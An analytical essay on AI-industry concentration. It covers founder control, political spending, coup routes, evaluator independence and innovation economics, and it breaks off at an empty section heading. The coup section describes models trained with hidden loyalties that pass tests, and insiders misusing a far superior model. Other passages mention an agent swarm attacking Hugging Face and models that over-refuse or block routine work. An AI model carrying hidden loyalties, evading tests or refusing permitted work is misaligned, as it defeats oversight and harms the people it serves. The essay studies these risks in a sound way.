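If a few companies make these decisions, it matters who can overrule the people running them. Anthropic's October 2026 filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public shareholders get one vote per share. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the six other co-founders belong to a company, Founder LLC, that holds a single Class F share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that this share carries 50.1% of the vote, so the founders can win a general shareholder vote even if every other shareholder opposes them.

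The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold Anthropic to its mission, limits the founders' power by electing most of the board. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that this could shield long-term research from investors who want quick returns, while leaving decisions about safety, access and acceptable uses to a small group. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The founders' special vote lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, and considers it a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety.

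SpaceX's share structure gives Elon Musk control of the company. Its publicly traded shares carry one vote each, while shares held by Musk and a few insiders carry ten. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) puts Musk's claim on the company's cash flows at about 42% and his share of the votes at more than 80%. Google and Facebook also went public with shares that gave their founders extra votes.

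OpenAI tried a different arrangement, in which a nonprofit board could overrule investors for the sake of the mission. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about companies that give boards like this power over investors. Only three companies have ever done so, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but Fried argues that this did not solve the underlying problem.

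Founders' votes would matter much less if rivals could take their companies' customers, but entrenchment removes that pressure. A rule that entrenches SpaceX therefore gives lasting power mostly to one person, while a rule that entrenches Anthropic gives it to seven people and a trust. Founder control can also serve safety, since investors cannot force a careful founder to hurry, but the public then has to rely on the founder staying careful.

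### Political money

AI companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a new network of political action committees, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million. The network, whose backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes candidates who favor strict AI laws. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that takes the opposite position on such laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals on model testing and job losses.

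Sums that are large in a congressional race can be tiny for a frontier developer. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, about 6,500 times its gift to Public First Action. Cost therefore does little to restrain such a company's political spending.

Companies in many industries spend on politics without being entrenched, so a safety rule would not create AI companies' political power, but it could change how they use it. Anthropic and people at OpenAI currently spend partly against each other, so legislators who disagree with one company may find an ally in another. If a rule permanently entrenched three companies, they would still disagree about some laws, but all three would benefit from any law that kept a fourth company out.

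### When power no longer needs many people

Powerful people have always depended on others to carry out their orders, and those others can refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. OpenAI's employees used a similar power over their board in 2023, when most of them threatened to quit unless it reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers could remove this check on the people who control it.

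In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought consider AI that surpasses human experts at the tasks a coup requires, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. A very small group, or even one person, might use such AI to seize power in an established democracy. The report describes three developments that could make this possible, and they depend on an oligopoly to very different degrees.

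| Route to a coup | What has to be true | Does it need few developers? |
|---|---|---|
| A head of state or commander replaces staff with AI loyal only to that leader | AI can do the staff's work, and neither its training nor the law stops it from obeying unlawful orders | No. One willing supplier is enough |
| People inside a developer give its AI a secret loyalty | The loyalty passes security tests, and the army or government then relies on that AI | Partly. It is easier if most systems come from one developer |
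| A few insiders alone can use a far superior model | The lead is large enough to defeat everyone else, and colleagues and officials cannot intervene in time | Mostly. It requires one project well ahead of the rest |

The first route would begin with a leader who already holds office. As machines take over more military and administrative work, fewer people remain who could refuse an illegal order, and the leader would give that order to systems that follow him personally. A developer might refuse to help. According to Bove, Anthropic has already refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the department then named the company a "supply-chain risk". But such a refusal protects people only if no equally capable developer agrees to do the work, so having more developers could make this route easier.

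A secret loyalty would start earlier, during training, when a developer's leaders could build a model that behaves normally in tests but acts for them when they need it to. If that model helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them without many people knowing. Armed forces might then buy robots or planning systems that would later turn against the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for hidden loyalties and advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The second recommendation is a direct argument against entrenchment, though three independent providers might be enough to satisfy it.

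The last route depends most on the race between developers. A company whose AI speeds up its research could pull ahead, and its leaders could reserve the new model for themselves and use it to gain money, political influence and weapons before anyone else could respond. This assumes that a lead of perhaps a few months can be decisive, that the company can run enough copies of the model, and that staff and governments do not notice or do not act. A second developer of equal strength would make this much harder, but nine others far behind would do little to prevent it, so the size of the lead matters more than the number of companies. A rule that raises costs adds to this danger if it removes the leader's closest competitor, but may add almost nothing if it removes one that was years behind.

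No army today could run without people, so the argument is a forecast about AI that can replace nearly all of them, but the remedies don't have to wait until then. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to share their most capable systems with several outside bodies so that no small group has sole use of them. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to respond to courts and legislatures, and would ban their use inside the United States. These measures would help regardless of the number of developers.

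### Domination by a well-behaved company

A coup would be a harm in the weak sense. In the strong sense, people have a complaint even if nothing like a coup ever happens. The Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known modern defense of this idea in *Republicanism* (1997).

Pettit argues that freedom requires the absence of domination, while on a common view people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. In his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. His example is a slave whose kindly master never gives her an order. Nobody interferes with her, but she does as she pleases only because her master lets her. Even if he is careful and generous, his power over her can still be arbitrary, because nothing forces him to take account of her interests.

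Pettit applies the idea to private power as well as to the state, and others have extended it to companies. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Private Government* (2017), compares employers to unaccountable governments, and Jamie Susskind, in *The Digital Republic* (2022), makes a republican case against the unchecked power of technology companies.

A frontier developer easily fits parts of the definition, since it can withdraw a model or change what the model refuses without consulting anybody. It is less clear that withholding a product counts as interference, because a baker who declines to sell bread to one customer does not normally make that person unfree. Pettit allows that an omission can count, and gives the example of a pharmacist who, for no good reason, refuses to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. A hospital that needs Mythos to find flaws in its systems before attackers do is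 in a similar position to that customer if no other model would serve. Whether a developer dominates its users therefore depends on how close the alternatives to its model are, and entrenchment prevents close alternatives.

Companies already answer to courts and customers, but only to a limited extent. Courts enforce contracts and punish fraud, and competition law forbids some refusals to deal. But in general a company may choose its customers, so a judge would have had little basis for changing who was on the Glasswing list. Customers have influence in proportion to what they spend. Large ones can negotiate, but a small clinic has little bargaining power, and people who are affected by a model without paying for it have none.

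The next objection is that users can leave. Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that competitive markets protect people from domination because someone who can easily go elsewhere is not at anyone's mercy. This helps explain why the number of developers can matter even on the strong view. A user who can choose among five unaccountable companies does not depend on any one of them. This protection requires that another company offer a comparable model, that switching be easy, and that the companies not all adopt the same policy. It also covers only customers. The grocer in the earlier example cannot leave an agent that his customers use, and a town whose water system is vulnerable to AI-assisted attack cannot protect itself by switching providers.

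Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, raise the deeper objection that people are less free to the extent that others are likely to stop them from doing things, so unused power matters only because its holder might use it. On their account, a slave whose master is almost certain never to interfere is almost completely free, and domination by a frontier developer is only the risk that it will abuse its power.

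Pettit replies that people under a master's power have to keep him friendly by flattering him and not annoying him, and that it would be strange to say flattery makes them free. Carter and Kramer can answer that this behavior already shows a loss of options, since a slave cannot both speak her mind and stay safe. Their account can therefore count much of what worries Pettit as a loss of freedom.

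Carter and Kramer's point matters in practice when choosing a safety rule. If a rule would make hospitals afraid to criticize their only supplier, that fear belongs among the rule's consequences, and adding a separate penalty for domination would count it twice. But even after all such consequences are counted, a person may reasonably resent needing another's permission, even when that permission is certain. That complaint is hard to quantify, but it favors enforceable rights of access and appeal, which address it directly, over lower prices or a promise of good behavior, which do not.

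### Would anyone else hold the power better?

Making the most capable models widely available would reduce dependence on the companies that own them, but it would also let more people use them to do harm. The case for restricting Mythos was based on that risk. Amodei adds that biological attacks may be harder to manage than cyberattacks because the attacker has a strong advantage. Even if most people with a model use it responsibly, they may do little to protect anyone from one person who uses it to make a pathogen.

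Having more developers could raise or lower the risk that one of them seizes power, because it adds people who might try but also adds rivals whose similar AI can detect and resist an attempt. Suppose the leaders of any one developer have a 2% chance of trying, and that a sole developer would succeed half the time. The chance of a successful seizure is then 1%. With five developers acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Five developers are therefore safer than one only if resistance from rivals cuts an attempt's chance of success from 50% to about 10% or less. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows that more developers are not automatically safer. It also assumes that the developers are equally capable. A developer far behind the leader would add to the number of possible attempts without adding much resistance.

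Public control of the most capable models can be more dangerous than private control. States have armies, police and prisons, and the loyal-staff route to a coup starts from a government office. The US government has also shown that it can use its power over AI suddenly. On June 12, 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, officials barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not detail the security concern. The company later reported that weaker models, including a Chinese open-weight one, could find the same flaws.

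By the time the government lifted the controls on June 30, politicians abroad had seen the risks of their countries' dependence. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British member of parliament who said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. American voters can at least remove their government, but a British hospital had no vote in Washington and no seat on Anthropic's board. Moving the decision from the company to the state therefore still left the hospital without a say in it.

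Anthropic then acted much as Pettit would expect of a party under another's power. It promised officials early access to new models, staff to work on government priorities, and computing power for government research. Bove suggests that the company had reasons besides its federal contracts to appease the administration, since it was preparing to sell shares and the government could turn off its models again. Some of these commitments may also improve safety, and Anthropic says they build on nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

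Amodei concludes that neither companies nor governments can be fully trusted with AI, and he cites the East India Company as a business that took on the powers of a state. He would require outside testing of the largest models and let the government block a release for any of four specified dangers, with protections against political favoritism. The proposal comes from an incumbent that could easily afford the tests, but it separates the people who build a model from those who judge whether it is safe to release. A similar rule could require developers that restrict access to publish their criteria and allow appeals. Developers would then have less power over people, even if only three remained, as long as the outside testers were independent enough to displease them.

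## How outside checks depend on the number of firms

Outside testers, government testing bodies, academic researchers, rival companies, and a frontier developer's own employees and customers can all catch its mistakes or hold it accountable for them. Critics of entrenchment fear that these checks weaken together when few developers remain.

| Who checks | How the check works | What changes when few developers remain |
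|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | They probe models and publish what they find, so that others can repeat the tests | A ban by one company closes off more of the frontier |
| External evaluators | They test models or inspect safety practices under an agreement with the developer | They have fewer companies to work with, so each can insist on harder terms |
| Rival developers | They test each other's models and win customers by being safer | Fewer are left to do it, and they can more easily agree to go easy on each other |
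| Employees | They warn regulators or the public, or resign | A critic has fewer places to work next |
| Customers | They take their business elsewhere after a failure | They have fewer places to take it |

### Researchers who need permission

Researchers can study an open-weight model without asking the developer for access. With a closed model, they can usually only send questions and read the answers. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that such testing misses flaws that deeper access would reveal. An auditor who has the model's parameters can calculate which inputs are likely to make it fail, instead of guessing, and can retrain it slightly to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Documents about how the company trained the model help the auditor decide where to look.

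A company can also suspend a researcher's account. Terms of use often forbid things that safety researchers need to do, such as tricking a model into giving dangerous instructions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers and concluded that the risk of suspensions and lawsuits discouraged research. It asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend accounts for such research, and a university or another independent body could vet the researchers so that criminals could not claim the same protection. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the paper.

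Having more developers helps researchers to a limited extent. A researcher banned by one of five companies can still study the other four, and a company that bans its critics looks bad beside one that welcomes them. But competition among the seven companies in the review had not led them to offer full protection.

### Rivals who test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

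Each company reported findings that the other might have preferred to keep quiet. Anthropic found OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. Anthropic also judged that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as its own or better. These findings are some evidence that the companies did not simply use the tests as advertising. But the exercise was a pilot, each company chose its own tests, and the models had already been released.

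A rival's tests of a company's model also depend on that company's permission. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but had promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests.

Vipra and Korinek had warned two years earlier that developers might agree to evaluate each other leniently, though they knew of no case of this happening. Having fewer developers gives each one more reason to expose a rival's flaws, but it also makes collusion easier. If a newly exposed flaw drives 100 customers away from one of two developers, the other gains all of them. With five equal developers, each of the four rivals gains 25, so each has less reason to pay for the test that finds the flaw. But two developers need only one understanding between them, and each knows that the other will test it next. Five developers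 form ten pairs, and a single company can break the arrangement by publishing an honest result. An outside body that chose the tests and published every result would remove most of the temptation to be lenient, however many developers there were.

### Employees who leave and customers who switch

Employees see more of a company's work than any outsider, but they can lose a lot by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticized the company. It dropped the threat after journalists exposed it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks without retaliation. Shares in an entrenched company are probably worth more, so the same threat would frighten its staff more.

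A critic who has another job to go to can speak more freely. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Anthropic was itself founded by a group of former OpenAI employees. Leike could have changed employers with only two developers in the world, as long as the other one wanted him, but founding Anthropic required a market that a newcomer could enter.

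However, staff who can leave do not always use that power for safety. In 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and it defeated a board whose purpose was to put the mission ahead of profit.

Customers are a weaker check on safety because they mostly judge what they can see. A hospital can tell that a model is slow or expensive, but not that it would help an attacker who phrased a request cleverly. Businesses move their spending between developers, as Google's loss of share shows, but there is no evidence in those figures that safety was the reason. Customers might also leave a company for being too careful, as coders had reason to do when Anthropic's classifiers blocked their routine work. A developer is most likely to learn something about safety from losing customers after a public failure, and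 then only if another company sells a comparable model.

### When four checkers are no better than one

Suppose each of four checkers has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, with their own access and methods, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But if the developer shows all four the same limited material and they run the same tests, they will find and miss the same flaws. The chance that all four miss this one may then be 50%, the same as with one checker.

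Most real cases probably lie in between. Let h be the chance that the flaw is somewhere no checker is allowed to look, and d the chance that a checker finds a flaw that it is allowed to look for. If the checkers otherwise work independently, the chance that n of them all miss it is

h + (1 − h) × (1 − d)ⁿ

The table below varies h while keeping each checker's overall chance of finding the flaw at 50%.

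| Chance that the flaw is off limits to everyone | Chance of a miss with one checker | With two | With four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When checkers cannot access 30% of flaws, a second checker still helps a fair amount, but even a hundred would miss at least 30%. Only wider access can lower that minimum. A licence requirement therefore does more damage if it drives out a developer with its own ways of testing rivals' models than if it drives out one whose staff would have run the standard tests. If the remaining companies can all insist on the same narrow terms of access, hiring more evaluators will accomplish little.

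### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

External evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident this year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is sound, since a model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside has tested it.

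In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. Amodei presented this as the part of his pacing plan that makes promises verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

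On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

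These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a METR review done under the old terms. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked it entirely, but did not block it or redact any of it.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed, under the redaction categories, most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

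Anthropic has also hired the consulting company Accenture, on very different financial terms. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Nobody has yet set standards for what an embedded evaluator may see or must report.

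This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. The announcement also mentions early discussions with Hugging Face, which will belong to Nvidia, an Anthropic shareholder, if the purchase goes through. Acquisitions by a few large companies can therefore reduce the number of independent evaluators as well as rival developers.

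### Karpf's objection

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the comparison with banking reveals the idea's weakness. Governments require banks to accept supervisors and can impose large fines, but an evaluator invited by the company has no such power behind it.

Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, he expects the money to come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. Either people will move back and forth between the company and the body that is supposed to check it, or the evaluators will be outmatched. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before the energy company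 collapsed in 2001.

Gyges (2026), whom Karpf cites, adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

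METR's record is the best reply, because METR has published disagreements with Anthropic of a kind that Arthur Andersen did not publish about Enron. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

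METR's funding also differs from what Karpf imagines. METR lives on donations, supplemented by a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. An earlier rule, as METR's founder Barnes explained, allowed donations from individual employees within limits. Karpf's criticism of evaluators paid by the people they evaluate fits Accenture much better.

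Publishing evidence helps outsiders judge whether friendships have made an evaluator's verdict more lenient. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should share as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra, who works at METR, gives its report on the Hugging Face incident as an example and says that anyone who reads it carefully can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Most of the best evidence is missing from the November assessment, so its readers have to trust METR's judgment, which is what Cotra wanted to avoid.

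Karpf is right about the pull of higher pay. Barnes has said that AI companies' pay has risen so fast that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree. The revolving door extends beyond METR. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind a leading index of AI companies' transparency, took a job at Google in October 2025. His co-authors had already finalized the scores, and they disclosed the move and had a colleague review his contributions, which is probably the most a voluntary project can do.

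The Enron comparison gives less support to his point about legal force. American law required Enron to have its accounts audited, so the failure of that audit shows that a legal duty is not enough when the company chooses and pays its auditor. Andersen, the auditor, approved the accounts even though it had many other clients and the $52 million it earned from Enron in 2000 was under 1% of its revenue. Having more AI developers to work for would not by itself make a paid evaluator willing to challenge them.

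Karpf and Gyges are plainly right on the narrower point that Anthropic could end the arrangement. If it did so today, METR could tell the public, and the company might lose customers and staff to a rival. If Anthropic were entrenched, most of them would have nowhere comparable to go, so the company would lose much less by sending METR away. Entrenchment therefore weakens voluntary oversight even if the evaluators stay as independent as they are now.

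### Who may work at the frontier

Embedding an evaluator gives access to a few people whom the company has approved. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski worries about those without access. Few outsiders can afford to build a frontier model, and the universities whose research made these systems possible mostly cannot access the best ones. If the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive companies, those companies decide which research gets done. Konwinski calls this a "permissioned frontier".

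Konwinski connects it to safety, arguing that medicine and aviation became safer because capable people could openly challenge accepted ideas and find mistakes. A researcher inside an AI company can do some of this, but the company decides what to study and publish. He proposes a research commons, an institution shared by universities and industry, with enough computing power and model access for independent scientists to work at the frontier. He concedes that it would never match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that limited resources would lead its scientists to ideas those companies overlook.

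The argument is persuasive about verifying claims and finding flaws, which usually take less money than building a model. It is less persuasive about dangerous research. Aviation engineers can publish the cause of a crash without helping anyone cause another, but a detailed account of how a model can assist with a biological weapon is itself dangerous. A commons would need rules about who sees such material, so researchers would still need permission to see it, though from different people. A fourth secretive company would do little to address Konwinski's complaint, because scientists would have one more possible employer but would still have to work for a company to do their research.

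### Whether more companies would be more open

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford, offers a rough test of whether competition makes developers open. Its researchers score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the data behind a model to its effects after release. In the latest edition, from December 2025, they scored 13 companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that prepared their own reports and six, including Anthropic, whose reports the researchers compiled.

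*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The number of frontier developers changed far too little over those two years to explain these swings. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index rather than a drop in transparency, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

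The differences between companies are larger still. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14, though all three were selling AI in the same year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to care about it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Customers may have some influence, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies selling only to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models. But IBM is not at the frontier and may have fewer secrets worth protecting. Five of the scored companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want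 to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

The index measures only what companies publish, so a company could score well and still refuse METR access. Even so, the scores are evidence against the simple claim that more developers mean more openness, because thirteen companies can all withhold the same information.

Competition can cause secrecy. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, and Google began withholding details of its models once ChatGPT had become a threat. A sole developer would not have this reason for secrecy, but it would also face less pressure to disclose information.

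Having more developers to work with adds only limited bargaining power for an evaluator. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If one of them refused access, METR could go to the other four, but it could not learn what it wanted to know about Anthropic's models by testing Google's. The other companies would help mainly as a comparison, since a developer finds it harder to call access impossible when a rival has already granted it. Two or three developers may be enough to provide that comparison.

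It is also easier to monitor every developer when there are only a few. Vipra and Korinek report that AI safety researchers have made this argument, and staffing figures give it some support. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders. Assigning six evaluators to each of four developers would take nearly all of them, while twenty developers would require 120.

A law could require even a small number of companies to admit evaluators, without relying on pressure from rivals. California and the European Union already require some transparency about the risks of frontier AI, according to the index team's announcement, which Writing Partners (2026) reposted. Losing a developer therefore damages outside checks most where access is voluntary, because losing one company that admits evaluators can leave the public with no example to cite to companies that refuse.

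## Whether newcomers bring safety innovations

Evaluators can show that a model is dangerous, but making it safer takes new methods. Critics of entrenchment expect many of these methods to come from newcomers. If so, a safety rule that keeps newcomers out could slow progress in safety. Economic theory offers a reason to think the critics are right, and the history of AI safety methods is short enough to check case by case.

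### Why an incumbent may turn down a safer design

Suppose a safer design costs $50 million to develop and would earn $120 million. An incumbent that already earns $100 million from its current product would gain only $20 million, because the new design would replace the old one. That is less than the development cost, so the incumbent declines. An entrant has no product to replace, so it gains the full $120 million and builds the design.

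Arrow derived this result, known as the replacement effect, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) for inventions that cut production costs. A monopolist whose profit would rise from P to P′ gains only P′ − P, while an outsider with a large enough improvement could license it to competing firms and collect all of P′ in royalties.

The monopolist also gains less from small improvements, because it sells fewer units than competing firms would. If customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, an invention that cuts the unit cost from 60 to 50 raises the monopolist's profit from 400 to 625, a gain of 225. Competing firms would sell 40 units at a price of 60, so an inventor who charged them a royalty of 10 per unit would collect 400.

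Arrow's argument was about a monopolist that no newcomer could challenge. He treated a company with a temporary lead as closer to a competitor, provided that others could enter with their own inventions. His argument therefore applies much more to an entrenched developer than to one that is only temporarily ahead.

According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, the ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product instead of a cheaper way to make an old one, because an incumbent can sell both products while an entrant has to compete with the old one. If the old design still earned the incumbent 60 from customers who don't need the safer one, the incumbent would earn 180 in total, a gain of 80, and would build the new design after all. If competition from the old design cut the entrant's earnings from 120 to 70, the entrant would have the weaker incentive. In the paper's model, a monopolist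 gains more than a newcomer would exactly when the new product is of higher quality, as a safer design presumably is. But the reversal depends on the old product keeping some of its customers, and a new AI model often takes most of its predecessor's business.

A bigger limitation is that the safer design has to be profitable. If it earned only 40 because most of the benefit went to people who never bought the product, the entrant would turn it down too. Arrow expected private companies to underinvest in research, especially basic research, even under competition, and concluded that governments or other bodies not run for profit should fund some of it.

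### How the threat of entry changes the decision

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied that an incumbent facing entry may innovate first to protect its position. As Griffith and Van Reenen explain in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021), one monopolist usually earns more than two competitors combined, so the incumbent has more to lose from entry than the entrant has to gain.

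In the earlier example, suppose an entrant with the safer design would earn 70 and leave the incumbent with 30. The incumbent would earn 120 if it built the design first and kept the entrant out. Building the design first would then gain the incumbent 90, because it would otherwise earn 30 rather than 100. The size of this gain depends on how likely entry is.

| Chance that an entrant builds the design if the incumbent does not | Incumbent's expected profit from doing nothing | Its gain from building first | Decision when the design costs 50 |
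|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 20 | Declines |
| 30% | 79 | 41 | Declines |
| 50% | 65 | 55 | Builds |
| 100% | 30 | 90 | Builds |

Gilbert and Newbery's reply fails when entry is impossible, because the incumbent is back to gaining 20. It also fails when entry is unlikely, since with these numbers the incumbent builds only if the chance of entry is above about 43%. A safety rule that cut the chance from 50% to 30% would therefore stop the incumbent from building too. The public could lose a safer design because the rule deterred an entrant that might have failed anyway.

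An incumbent that moves first doesn't always help the public, because, as Gilbert and Newbery pointed out, it may patent an invention only to keep it from rivals and never use it. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their result assumes nobody can sell a patent. If companies can trade patents, an entrant that is better at research wins the patent race. Patents matter less in AI safety, where developers have published many of their main methods and anyone can copy them. An incumbent that publishes a safety method first may gain a good reputation, but rivals can still use the method.

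### Patents and competition in British industry

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. The study covered 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by each industry's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation peaked where profits, after allowing for the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales.

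Because innovation could itself change how much competition an industry has, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from privatizations, the European single market and rulings by Britain's monopolies commission. They still found an upside-down U relationship between competition and innovation.

They explain the curve by how close rivals are in technology. When two companies are equally advanced, competition lowers both companies' profits, and either can raise its own by pulling ahead. A company that is far behind has less to gain from catching up if competition will take most of its new profits. More competition therefore encourages innovation among close rivals but discourages it in companies that are far behind. For AI, this suggests that losing a developer near the frontier would weaken the leader's motive to innovate, while losing one that was years behind might make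 little difference.

But Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, criticizes how this line of research defines competition. In many of its models, more competition means that rivals copy an invention faster, which unsurprisingly discourages inventors. He thinks it is better to ask whether a company can win or protect profitable sales by offering customers something better, which is close to what contestability means here. He would presume that a merger between the only two companies researching a particular problem harms innovation, unless they could show otherwise. By the same reasoning, a rule that drives out a developer does the most harm if nobody else is pursuing that developer's approach.

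Other British studies, which Griffith and Van Reenen review, found that industries produced more innovations after they became less concentrated or more open to imports. Within an industry, however, companies with larger market shares innovated more. None of these studies separates safety innovations from others. A patent for a more addictive product would count as much as one for a safer product if later patents cited it as often.

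### Where AI's safety methods came from

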